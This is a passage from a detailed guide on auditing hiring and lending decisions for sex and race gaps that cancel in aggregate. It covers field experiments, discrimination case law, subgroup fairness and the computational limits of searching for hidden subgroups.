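The speed matters because bias correction repeats the calculation on many subsamples. Sheelo and colleagues completed one analysis of brain scans in 14.5 minutes, compared with a projected 21 days for the previous method. *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives exact Gaussian formulas for three or more sources, although the theoretical conflicts described earlier apply again in that case.

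These Gaussian methods are a poor choice for finding masked disparity, however. A Gaussian model describes variables only by their averages, variances and covariances, so it captures only straight-line relationships. In the balanced XOR advertisement, every pair of variables has a covariance of zero, so a Gaussian estimator would estimate both local and marginal disparity as zero. It would also miss a lender that favours young customers with high incomes and old customers with low incomes, if the two patterns balance.

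For non-Gaussian data, Sheelo and colleagues point to a 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues, which first uses a neural network to transform the variables so that each source is roughly jointly Gaussian with the target. The transformation must be reversible, so a variable with two values, such as sex or a yes-or-no decision, will still have two values afterward and cannot become Gaussian.

For an ordinary audit with a yes-or-no decision and a modest number of strata, software for discrete data is enough. The *Partial Information Decomposition* page for the program dit lists more than ten measures, with known objections to several, and identifies which can produce negative parts. The optimiser in dit sometimes misses the minimum, so an auditor should compare the result with the limits given earlier. For three sources, *MaxEnt3D_Pid* (Makkeh, Chicharro and colleagues, 2019) reports how closely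 each solution meets the conditions for a true minimum. Neither program corrects for small samples when given the observed proportions as input.

### An order of steps

1. **Choose the variables first.** Before looking at the decisions by sex, list the second variables to check, the bins for any scores and the smallest gap that would matter. Find out how people came to have each value of W. If sex may have influenced it, the split can create a false alarm.

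2. **Tabulate the counts.** For each stratum, record how many men and women applied and how many the system approved. Report separately the number of people in strata that contain only one sex, since those strata give no comparison.

3. **Compare the gaps.** Put the overall gap next to the gap in each stratum, with standard errors. If the gaps differ in direction, calculate the average within-stratum gap and the distribution term to see what makes the overall gap small.

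4. **Test for any local disparity.** Shuffle sex within strata and compare the real figure with the shuffled ones.

5. **Test for opposite signs.** Use the Breslow–Day test or an interaction term to check whether the gaps differ, then the Gail–Simon test to check whether they point in opposite directions. If W is a score, use a regression that allows the gap to change along it.

6. **Allow for the number of tests.** With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Use a stricter threshold for each, or search half of the records and confirm the result on the other half. A search for subgroups that nobody has named in advance needs stronger safeguards.

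7. **Measure the masked part.** Correct the local and marginal disparities for bias, then report the range of synergy that they allow. Give the gaps in percentage points too, because few readers can judge a figure in bits.

8. **Look for the cause.** If the gaps are opposite and too large for chance, submit matched profiles to the system, changing only the sex, and examine how the organisation produced W.

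9. **State what the audit could have missed.** If no test is significant, report the smallest opposite gaps that the sample had a good chance of detecting. With 100 men and 100 women in each of two strata and approval rates near 50%, that is about 20 points in each direction.

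## Hiring cases in which gaps cancel

An auditor can send matched profiles to employers as well as to software. In a correspondence experiment, researchers answer real job advertisements with fictitious applications, assign the names at random and record which applicants hear back. The names then caused any difference between men and women beyond sampling error. Splitting the results by employer also avoids the false alarm that a biased test can cause, because an applicant's sex does not affect which employer receives the application.

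### An average gap of zero across 108 employers

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) describes an experiment with over 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, which together employed about 15 million people. The researchers sampled up to 125 entry-level vacancies per company, each in a different county. Most vacancies received eight applications, four with distinctively white names and four with distinctively black ones. Half of all names were distinctively female. The outcome was whether the employer tried to contact the applicant within 30 days, which happened for 24% of applications.

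Women's contact rate was 0.02 percentage points higher than men's, with a standard error of 0.30 points. The data therefore rule out an average gap of more than about 0.6 points in either direction. An auditor who looked only at this average would report that these employers treated men and women alike.

But the gaps at individual companies had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Kline and colleagues estimate that they were spread almost symmetrically around zero. Many companies showed very little bias, and a few showed a lot, some in favor of men and some in favor of women. The 20% of companies with the largest gaps accounted for 56% of the total difference in treatment, counting gaps in both directions as positive.

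### Separating real differences from noise

The average company received about 774 applications. At the contact rates in the experiment, its observed gap would have a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points from chance alone.

Kline and colleagues remove the noise by subtraction:

true variance ≈ variance of the observed gaps − average squared standard error

For example, if the standard error were 3 points at every company, an observed standard deviation of 4 points would imply a true standard deviation of √(16 − 9), or about 2.6 points.

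A more intuitive way to make the same correction is to multiply the gaps for each pair of vacancies at the same company, then average the products. The chance errors at the two vacancies are independent, so on average they add nothing to the product, leaving only what the company's vacancies have in common.

Two further checks use the same idea. Kline and colleagues sent the applications in five waves. The standard deviation of the gaps across companies was 2.9 points when they compared each company's gaps in different waves, and 2.7 points when they compared its gaps in different states, so the differences between companies were stable over time and across states.

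They also tested whether all 108 companies could have the same true gap. The test statistic was 205, but it would average 107 if the gaps were equal. Separate tests rejected the hypothesis that no company discriminated against men (p < 0.01) and the hypothesis that no company discriminated against women (p = 0.05). Together, these two tests serve the same purpose as the Gail–Simon test for opposite effects, although the evidence of bias against women only just reaches the usual threshold.

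Identifying the companies responsible is much harder. Fourteen had a gap that was significant at the 5% level, compared with about five expected by chance. When Kline and colleagues limited the expected share of false accusations to 5%, only one company remained, a clothing retailer that favoured women. An auditor can therefore have strong evidence that opposite gaps exist without being able to identify most of the companies that have them.

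*A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, graded the companies instead of testing whether each gap was exactly zero. Four companies received a grade indicating a strong preference for male names, and four received one indicating a strong preference for female names. The other companies' preferences were negligible. The grades explain nearly half of the variation between companies, and the researchers estimate that fewer than 2% of the comparisons implied by the grades are misleading. They caution that a grade is not a finding that a company broke the law.

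### Which employers favour which sex

Industry accounts for about half of the variation between companies. The table gives estimates for selected industries. Each estimate combines a company's own noisy result with the pattern across all 108 companies, so a single extreme result counts for less.

| Industry | Companies | Gap, men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing stores | 4 | −6.1 |
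| Securities brokers | 2 | −1.1 |
| Health services | 5 | −0.9 |
| General merchandise | 12 | −0.1 |
| Business services | 3 | 0.0 |
| Food stores | 5 | +0.9 |
| Car and other repair services | 3 | +1.5 |
| Wholesalers of durable goods | 2 | +3.4 |

Each industry has so few companies that only the broad pattern is reliable. The gap between men and women did not vary detectably from state to state.

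Employers also tended to favour women for jobs dealing with customers and men for jobs requiring manual skills. Kline and colleagues found signs of this even among jobs at the same company, so a company's average may hide opposite gaps on its shop floor and in its warehouse. The evidence for this pattern within companies is weaker, however, because differences between job titles were not significant once they had accounted for the company.

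Hiring software does not seem to explain the pattern. Of the 108 companies, 83 took applications through outside hiring platforms, which often advertise automated screening. But the gaps varied little across platforms, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points.

### Why the racial gap does not cancel

Applicants with distinctively black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear from an employer than those with distinctively white names. The gap varied between companies, but the data showed no evidence that any company favoured black applicants.

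| | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap (points) | 0.02 | 2.1 |
| Standard deviation between companies (points) | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Typical size of a company's gap, ignoring direction (points) | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Companies identified as discriminating | 1 | 23 |

The third row is the root mean square, √(average² + standard deviation²), which is useful here because mutual information grows roughly with the square of a gap. By that measure, the companies treated men and women almost as unequally as they treated white and black applicants. An audit of the overall rates would detect the racial disparity but miss the gender disparity.

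Assuming every company has the average contact rate, both local disparities are about 0.0007 bits, less than a hundredth of the local disparity of the 70/30 advertisement. The masking here is nearly complete, but the disparity it hides is modest. Because the names are random, the shortcut for synergy applies, and the excess of local over marginal disparity is also evidence of masking in the causal sense.

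The gap between men and women in the same data also cancels across race. A female name raised a white applicant's chance of contact by 0.7 points and lowered a black applicant's by 0.7 points. Neither effect is clearly distinguishable from zero, but the 1.4-point difference between them is statistically significant.

### The direction follows the occupation

Companies that favoured men tended to be in industries that employ few women. Galos and Coppock (2023), in *Gender composition predicts gender bias*, found the same relationship across occupations in many countries. They reanalysed 57 experiments that had randomised the sex of fictitious applicants. Women did better in 37 experiments and men in the other 20, with an average advantage for women of 1.2 points. Galos and Coppock give this average little weight because it depends on which occupations researchers happened to study.

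They instead calculated the gap separately for each occupation in each experiment, which produced 298 estimates. They matched these to labour statistics on the share of workers in the occupation who were women, and fitted a line that gives more weight to the more precise estimates:

women's callback rate − men's callback rate = −3.02 + 8.15 × share of women

The line predicts a 3.0-point disadvantage for women in an occupation with no women and a 5.1-point advantage in one with only women. It crosses zero where women are 37% of the workforce, so experiments in occupations that averaged 37% women should show no overall gap. As with the 70/30 advertisement, whether the gaps cancel depends on the mix of cases as well as on how decision-makers behave.

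The slope has a standard error of 1.50 and changes little when the comparison is limited to experiments from the same country or the same year. *Errata On Galos and Coppock (2023)* corrects a few minor figures but does not change these estimates.

The sex composition of an occupation leaves much of the variation in gaps unexplained. True gaps scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. In an occupation with equal numbers of men and women, the line predicts an advantage for women of 1.1 points, but this scatter implies that men would have the advantage in nearly four out of ten such occupations, so an auditor cannot assume the direction of a gap from the occupation alone.

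Single experiments rarely reveal the pattern. Galos and Coppock could estimate a slope within 37 of the experiments, and only seven of those slopes were statistically significant. An employer that tests its own hiring in a few occupations would probably get an inconclusive result.

Because labour markets and employment policies differ between countries, Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, pooled only US experiments, 37 in all, with 243,202 applications from 1990 to 2022. They found no significant overall gap between men and women, but the sex composition of the occupation again predicted the bias.

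The cancellation may be weakening. *On the trajectory of discrimination* (2023) combined 85 field experiments spanning 44 years. In mixed jobs and jobs stereotyped as male, the bias against women had disappeared by 2009 and then, if anything, slightly reversed. The bias against men in jobs stereotyped as female had not changed. This is compatible with Galos and Coppock's slope if the whole line has shifted in women's favour. The average would then show a modest advantage for women and understate the bias against men in female-dominated jobs, but fewer jobs would favour men.

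Audits of language models that screen applicants need the same breakdown. An auditor can submit one résumé under different names for many occupations, but pooling the results could hide opposite preferences. A model that reproduced the decisions in these experiments would favour men for some jobs and women for others, and might still select men and women at equal rates overall.

### Whether cancellation across employers matters

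One reason to worry less about gaps that cancel is that rejected applicants can go elsewhere. A man rejected by a clothing store can apply to a wholesaler, where men may have an advantage. Kline and colleagues connect this to the economist Gary Becker's argument that workers who know which employers discriminate can avoid them. They suggest that the preference for women in women's clothing stores may be common knowledge, whereas racial discrimination may be harder for applicants to anticipate. If so, a gap between men and women would do less damage than a racial gap of the same size.

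The argument works only if the alternatives are equally good. Galos and Coppock point out that male-dominated occupations generally pay more, so equal numbers of lost opportunities would not mean equal losses. They lacked wage data for the occupations, so they could not test the relationship with pay directly. In a 1990s experiment that Kline and colleagues cite, expensive restaurants, where staff earned more, discriminated against women, while cheaper restaurants slightly preferred them. The study was small, with 130 applications to 65 restaurants. The same objection applied to the XOR advertisement.

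An employer cannot legally excuse its own discrimination by pointing to opposite discrimination by other employers. Title VII applies to each employer's conduct, and Kline and colleagues note that an employer has nominally violated it if its decision to contact an applicant depends on the applicant's perceived sex. Whether an employer can rely on its own balanced totals is a harder legal question.

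### Phillips: many women hired, but no mothers of young children

In 1966 the Martin Marietta Corporation told Ida Phillips that it was not accepting applications from women with pre-school-age children, though it employed men with children of that age. About 70 to 75% of applicants for the job Phillips wanted, assembly trainee, were women, as were 75 to 80% of the people hired. On those figures, women's chance of being hired was at least equal to men's and possibly up to 1.7 times as high.

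A federal trial court ruled for Martin Marietta without a trial. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court set that ruling aside and sent the case back. An employer may not refuse to hire mothers of young children while hiring fathers of young children, unless business necessity justifies the difference. Legal Momentum, a group that joined a brief in the case, adds in its summary, *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp*, that this holds even without proof of discrimination against women overall.

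Under such a policy, men and women can have the same overall hiring rate. Suppose an employer hires 20% of male applicants, whether or not they have young children. A fifth of the women who apply have young children, and the employer hires none of them. If it hires 25% of the other women, its overall rate for women is also 20%. The gap is then 20 points in favour of men among applicants with young children and 5 points in favour of women among the rest.

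The real policy could have been even harder to detect from records. If a company turns mothers away before they apply, its files may contain no rejected mothers. The data would then include only women the company was willing to consider, and no split of the data would reveal the policy. An auditor would have to ask how people got into the records, as with the customers a bank assigned to its branches.

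### Teal: equal promotions after an unequal test

*Phillips* concerned a rule that openly treated mothers and fathers differently, which lawyers call disparate treatment. A disparate-impact claim concerns a practice that is neutral on its face, such as a written test, but excludes more of one group without adequate justification. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held that balanced promotions did not excuse a test with unequal results. William Brennan wrote the majority opinion in the 5–4 decision, according to Ballotpedia's *Connecticut et al. v. Teal et al. (1982)*.

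Suppose an employer tests 100 white and 100 black candidates for promotion, and only those who pass can go on to the next stage.

| | White | Black | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63 |
| Promoted, of those who passed | 20 of 80 | 20 of 50 | 1.6 |
| Promoted overall | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1 |

The test fails the four-fifths rule, but overall selection rates are equal. With the test result as W in the gap formula, the average gap within levels is −9.75 points and the distribution term is +9.75. The employer's preference for black candidates at the second stage exactly offsets their lower pass rate on the test.

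The argument for accepting the equal totals is that a disparate-impact claim depends on statistics about groups, and nobody has to show that a particular candidate failed because of race. If group figures are enough to create the claim, group figures for the final result should be able to rebut it. The candidates wanted promotion, and the test was only a step towards it.

Incentives are another argument for legally protecting employers that correct a test's imbalance at a later stage. An employer that discovers a problem with its test may need years to replace it. Without legal protection, it has less reason to correct the imbalance in the meantime and might instead abandon a test that was useful on the whole.

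The opposing argument is that individuals apply for promotion, not groups. The 50 black candidates who failed gain nothing from the promotion of 20 others. If the test is unrelated to the job, they lost their chance for no good reason. If black candidates had passed at the white rate, 30 more of them would have reached the second stage. The adjustment also gives white candidates who passed a new grievance, since their chance of promotion was 25%, compared with 40% for black candidates who passed.

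The disagreement is therefore about whether a benefit to one member of a group can make up for a loss to another. The fifth premise of the case against the XOR advertisement is that it cannot, and the result in Teal is consistent with that premise. An unequal component can still be lawful, because an employer can defend a test as job-related. The preference at the second stage is not always evidence of bias either. If the test underrates black candidates, those who pass may on average be better qualified than the white candidates who pass, so promoting more of them could be fair.

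The "bottom line" provision of the Uniform Guidelines is in some tension with this result. It guides only the enforcement agencies, and after Teal an employer cannot assume that the same equal totals will defeat a lawsuit by a candidate who failed one component.

### Enforcement in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law, although the statute and the Supreme Court's decisions still stand. Executive Order 14281 aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. The EEOC's enforcement plan for fiscal years 2025 to 2029 prioritizes disparate treatment. Kalpana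 Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".

The June opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel leaves disparate-impact lawsuits possible but would make them harder to win if courts followed it. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, it requires plaintiffs to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity, rather than just point to an imbalanced workforce. Teal also focuses on the individual practice, and under that decision an equal total is not enough to excuse discrimination.

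Former agency leaders dispute the constitutional argument. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they say the Supreme Court has repeatedly treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible. They also say the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

The EEOC has meanwhile been withdrawing its own guidance. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It also sent its plan to rescind the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). According to the EEOC's summary, the plan would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines (National Law Review).

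These changes matter less for the gaps that Kline and colleagues found than for cases like Teal. An employer that responds differently to the same application under a man's and a woman's name engages in disparate treatment, which remains the EEOC's priority. But the agency brings few cases of any kind. The employment law firm Littler (2026) counted about 97 lawsuits on substantive issues in the fiscal year that ended on September 30.

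Outside auditors may also lose data. The commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending the workforce reports in which employers give the sex and race of their staff. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Kotagal argued that disparate-impact analyses, investigations and employers' own assessments still need this information. A company that stopped recording sex and race could not compare overall rates between groups or check for opposite gaps within them.

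## Several attributes at once and the search for hidden subgroups

In *Phillips*, a high hiring rate for women hid the exclusion of mothers with young children. A second sensitive attribute, such as race, or a variable the auditor never thought to check can also define a hidden subgroup.

### Black women at General Motors

Before 1970, General Motors employed one black woman at its St. Louis assembly plant, as a janitor. Other women made car seats and upholstery in the plant's "cushion room", but none of them were black. The Eighth Circuit's *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977) records that the company hired six black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974 it laid off its most recent hires because of a recession. The workforce fell by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378, and every black woman except the janitor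 lost her job.

Five black women sued General Motors on behalf of black women as a group. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri held that they could allege race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". The sex claim failed partly because the company had hired women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, although those women were white. The court dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another lawsuit. It warned against creating new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The Eighth Circuit did not "subscribe entirely" to this reasoning. It affirmed part of the result on other grounds and reversed the rest.

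Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, argued that the 1976 ruling in *DeGraffenreid* protected black women only where their experience matched that of white women or black men. She called the problem intersectionality. She also pointed out that white men who allege reverse discrimination are a combined class. If their employer treats white women and black men well, they cannot prove discrimination by race or sex alone, yet she found no court that had rejected their claims for that reason. Other courts, including the Fifth Circuit in 1980, disagreed with *DeGraffenreid*.

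Another of Crenshaw's cases, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, shows the opposite difficulty, that a subgroup can be too small for a disparity to be statistically significant. A black woman alleged discrimination in promotions, and the courts would not let her represent all women or all black employees, so she had to rely on statistics about black women alone. Promoting just two more black women would have brought their share of supervisors to the expected level, and the court found the evidence insufficient. If a fair process promotes two black women on average, it will promote none about 14% of the time, so even total exclusion would not be statistically significant.

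### Equal rates for each sex and each race

*DeGraffenreid* turned on whether General Motors had hired women at all, not on whether its hiring rates were equal. But equal rates would not have ruled out the exclusion of black women either. Suppose a firm hires 200 of 1,000 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Hired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| Black men | 100 | 40 | 40% |
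| White women | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| Black women | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The firm hires 20% of men, 20% of women, 20% of white applicants and 20% of black applicants. An auditor who checks sex and race separately finds no gap.

The XOR rule is the extreme case. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that approves black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If the four groups are the same size, each sex and each race has an approval rate of 50%. They call this "fairness gerrymandering" and stress that it can happen without anyone intending it.

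In the firm's records, neither sex nor race alone carries any information about who gets a job. Together they carry 0.056 bits, all of it synergy under any non-negative definition. Crenshaw had written that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". *Untangling Synergistic Effects of Intersecting Social Identities with Partial Information Decomposition* (Varley and Kaminski, 2022) tested a statistical version of that idea. It found that race and sex together carried information about income that neither carried alone, and that such synergies stayed largely constant from year to year.

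Their figures are not masked disparities, because they take an outcome such as income or health as the target instead of the sensitive attribute. A person's income also depends on many people's decisions, so this kind of synergy does not show that any particular employer treated someone unfairly.

### Weighting a gap by the size of the group

To catch such patterns, Kearns and colleagues start with a collection of groups defined by protected attributes. For each group g, let α(g) be its share of the population and β(g) the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate, ignoring direction. A rule satisfies subgroup fairness with tolerance γ if

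α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ, for every group g in the collection

The product is the number of extra or missing approvals in the group, as a share of the whole population. At the firm above, black women are 10% of applicants and their hiring rate is 20 points below the overall rate. The product is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 20 missing hires per 1,000 applicants. An auditor who set the tolerance at 0.02 would pass this firm even though it hires no black women.

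The weighting has a statistical purpose, because the auditor can ignore groups too small to measure. Consider ten yes-or-no attributes. A group can require either value of each attribute or leave it open, which gives 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 groups, not counting the whole population. For K groups, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of records:

n = ln(2K ÷ δ) ÷ 2ε²

With this many records, the auditor can estimate the share of the population that is both in a given group and approved. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates for all K groups are within ε of the true shares. For an error of 1 percentage point and 95% confidence, testing one group takes about 18,400 records and testing all 59,048 takes about 73,400, only about four times as many. Estimating each small group's own approval rate to the same accuracy would take far more records.

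The choice of attributes matters more than the number of groups. The XOR advertisement for skilled men and unskilled women satisfies subgroup fairness perfectly if the groups are defined only by sex, race and other protected attributes. But if the auditor adds skill, "skilled people" becomes a group, and an employer who favours skilled applicants of both sexes would fail the audit. The auditor should instead compare men and women at each skill level.

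### Rules that hide from every pair

A rule can also combine three attributes. Suppose a lender gives each applicant one point for being a woman, one for being black and one for being at least 40, and approves everyone with an odd total. This is a three-way XOR, also called a parity rule.

| | Under 40 | 40 or over |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0% | 100% |
| White women | 100% | 0% |
| Black men | 100% | 0% |
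| Black women | 0% | 100% |

If all eight groups are the same size, the lender approves half of black women, half of women over 40 and half of every other group defined by one or two of these attributes. An auditor who has learned from *DeGraffenreid* to combine race and sex still finds nothing. Only when all three attributes are fixed does the disparity appear:

I(Z₁;Ŷ) = 0, I(Z₁;Ŷ|Z₂) = 0, I(Z₁;Ŷ|Z₂,Z₃) = 1 bit

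Many search methods, including ordinary decision trees, add one attribute at a time. They split the records by whichever attribute shows the largest gap, then repeat this within each part. Under a three-way parity rule, the first two splits show no gap to guide the search, even if they happen to use the right attributes. An auditor with 100 recorded attributes would have to try up to 161,700 sets of three, or about 75 million sets of five for a five-way rule.

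An unbalanced population makes the search easier. If 60% of people in every group are under 40, the lender approves 60% of white women and 40% of white men, so an audit by race and sex together now finds a gap. An audit by any single attribute still finds none if half of each sex is black.

The size weighting makes parity rules harder to catch. When a rule uses k balanced attributes, each of the smallest groups has a share of 1/2ᵏ and a gap of 50 points, so the product is 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, or 0.125 for two attributes, 0.0625 for three and 0.0005 for ten. A lender could decide every application by a ten-way parity rule and still meet a tolerance of 0.001 for all 59,048 groups. The group "people with an odd total" would have a product of 0.25, but fixing the values of some attributes cannot define that group.

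### What no algorithm can do

Even with unlimited computing power, an auditor cannot demand fairness for every possible group, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassified, as Kearns and colleagues observe. The auditor therefore has to choose a limited collection of groups before looking at the results. Kearns and colleagues measure a collection's richness by its VC dimension, the largest number of people that its groups can divide in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite, a large enough sample gives reliable estimates for every group, even if the collection is infinite.

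A second limit concerns parity rules. Suppose there are d balanced, independent yes-or-no attributes, so there are 2ᵈ − 1 possible parity rules, one for each set of attributes. Take any group with share α, and work out its weighted gap under each rule in turn. Because the parity rules are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of these gaps have a fixed total:

Σ (weighted gap)² = α(1 − α) ÷ 4 ≤ 1/16

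A single group can therefore have a weighted gap of 0.05 or more under at most 25 rules, since 25 × 0.05² = 1/16. With 30 attributes there are over a billion rules, so an auditor who compares group rates would have to check at least 43 million groups to be sure of detecting the lender's rule, however those groups were chosen.

An auditor with individual records can get around this if the rule has no exceptions. Each record then gives a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, and a computer can solve thousands of these equations quickly. A few random exceptions make this method fail. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) describes learning parities from such noisy data as a long-standing open problem.

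### What no fast algorithm can do, if P ≠ NP

Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing for subgroup fairness is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning. This problem assumes that some rule in a given class predicts the labels fairly well, and the task is to find one that beats chance by at least a small margin. "Agnostic" means that no rule in the class has to be perfect.

The connection is easy to see when the overall approval rate is 50%. Suppose a group has an unusually high approval rate. Someone who guesses "approved" for its members and "rejected" for everyone else will be right with probability

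accuracy = ½ + 2 × α(g) × β(g)

If the group's approval rate is unusually low, the guess is that the classifier rejects its members and approves everyone else. In the two-way XOR example, black men have a weighted gap of 0.125, and guessing that the classifier approves only black men is right 75% of the time. Finding an unfair group is therefore the same task as predicting decisions from protected attributes, so hardness results for prediction also apply to auditing.

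Feldman and colleagues proved one of the strongest of these results, which covers conjunctions, such as "black, female and over 40", and halfspaces, which are groups defined by a weighted score and a cut-off. Finding a halfspace that matches 51% of the labels is NP-hard, even if some conjunction matches 99% of them. In an audit with balanced decisions, this means a group could have a weighted gap of 0.245, almost the maximum of 0.25, yet no polynomial-time algorithm could be relied on to find a group with a gap of even 0.005.

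This result assumes that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. It does not rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger claim that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. Even if that hypothesis is false, auditing is still hard as long as P ≠ NP, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential time and still much too slow to count as polynomial. For auditors that use random choices, the result needs the slightly stronger assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithms.

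Even if P ≠ NP, auditing need not take exponential time. For conjunctions, Feldman and colleagues cite an agnostic learning algorithm whose running time grows roughly as 2^√n, where n is the number of attributes. However, its output is a complicated combination of parities, which would be hard to explain to an employer or a court.

These are worst-case results. A laptop can check all 59,048 groups for ten attributes, and ordinary learning methods often succeed on problems that are hard in theory. However, *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) reports that Hsu and colleagues demonstrated computational hardness even for simple-looking data whose features follow a Gaussian distribution.

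### Training against the worst subgroup

Because of this equivalence, an auditor can use an ordinary prediction method to search for unfair groups. Kearns and colleagues build this search into training as a game between two algorithms, the Auditor and the Learner. In each round, the Auditor looks for the group with the largest weighted gap under the models trained so far. The Learner then fits a new model with a penalty for the groups found in earlier rounds. The final classifier chooses at random among all the models.

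*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on four datasets. The study compared false positive rates, so the group's share in the formula counts only people whose true label is negative. The main dataset describes 1,994 American communities, and the model predicted which had high rates of violent crime. The groups were halfspaces over 18 attributes, mostly about race.

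Without a fairness constraint, the model had an error rate of 12% and a weighted gap of 0.026, equivalent to a 26-point difference in false positive rates for a group with a 10% share. Training with a fairness constraint reduced the weighted gap to less than 0.005 and raised the error rate to 16%. Always predicting "low crime" would be wrong 30% of the time.

The Auditor's search is a heuristic, so it could have missed a larger gap. To check, Kearns and colleagues kept two protected attributes, the percentages of white and black residents, and examined 400 groups by brute force. At the start, 61% of the groups had a weighted gap above 0.02. After 1,301 rounds, the largest weighted gap in any group was below 0.0028. This supports the heuristic with two attributes, but the same check is infeasible with 18.

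The starting gaps in that test were not a case of masking. The model wrongly labelled communities with many white and few black residents as violent more often than others, which a simple comparison by race could have found. The better evidence comes from models that Kearns and colleagues trained to equalise false positive rates for one protected attribute at a time:

| Dataset | Result of training on one attribute at a time |
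|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | Subgroup gaps fell, but much less than with subgroup training |
| Law School | Subgroup gaps fell almost as far as with subgroup training |
| Adult | Subgroup gaps fell, but much less than with subgroup training |
| Student | No consistent effect on subgroup gaps |

On the Student data, subgroup training eliminated the weighted gap and lowered accuracy by 2 points. Training on single attributes reduced the gap to 0.002 at best and lowered accuracy by over 3 points. So equal rates for each attribute did not reliably produce equal rates for their combinations, although they usually helped. Kearns and colleagues measured everything on the training records, and the Student dataset has only 396 records, so the gaps on new data could be larger.

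The random choice among models also needs care, because one model may favour a group while another disfavours it, and the two gaps then cancel in the average. If the organisation draws a model separately for each person, everyone has the averaged chance, as with the coin-flip advertisement. But if it draws one model for everyone, the people whom that model disfavours bear the whole gap.

### Other ways to check many groups

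Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a related standard, multicalibration, for models that output probabilities. As Kearns and colleagues explain it, about 30% of the people who receive a prediction of 30% should turn out positive, and the same should hold for every other prediction and within every group in the collection. Suppose that black men and white women always repay their loans and nobody else does. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance of repaying is correct on average for each sex and each race, but it fails multicalibration when the collection includes groups that combine race and sex.

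Multicalibration protects subgroups from inaccurate predictions but not from unequal approvals. A model that predicted these repayments perfectly would satisfy it, and a lender who followed the model would apply the XOR rule. Multicalibration also depends on an agnostic learning algorithm for the collection of groups, so it does not avoid the computational problem.

The risk of false alarms from repeated tests is also much larger here. If a rule is fair to all 59,048 groups, about 2,950 will still look unfair at the 5% level. Limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistaken findings among those reported, is less severe than trying to avoid every mistake. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that meets the condition

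p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ 0.05 × i ÷ 59,048

The auditor reports that group and all those ranked above it. The auditor can report a single group only if its p-value is below about 0.0000008, but if 1,000 groups show strong evidence, the threshold rises to 0.0008. The groups overlap, which can invalidate the basic guarantee. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) repeatedly resample the data to bound disparities over many overlapping groups at once, including infinite collections of groups. Their method can flag groups that a model serves badly and certify others as adequately served.

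An auditor who can query the model can choose which people to ask about. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) introduces queries that contain one person from each protected group. The model's owner returns only the differences between the decisions, which makes it harder for the auditor to copy the model. For the XOR advertisement, a man and a woman who are both skilled give a difference of +1, a man and a woman who are both unskilled give −1, and pairs with different skill levels give 0. The average over random pairs is 0, but the auditor can also plot the average difference against a feature, and a plot against skill would reveal the opposite gaps.

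The groups are fixed in advance, however, and the plots use one feature at a time. If the favoured sex depended on the XOR of skill and region, the plots for skill and region would both be flat. In tests on three datasets with 1,000 queries, the method usually estimated overall disparity more accurately than direct estimation or reconstructing the model, except where reconstruction was exact. It also stayed accurate when an owner falsified answers. In one test, a corruption level of 40% raised the error only from 0.019 to 0.021.

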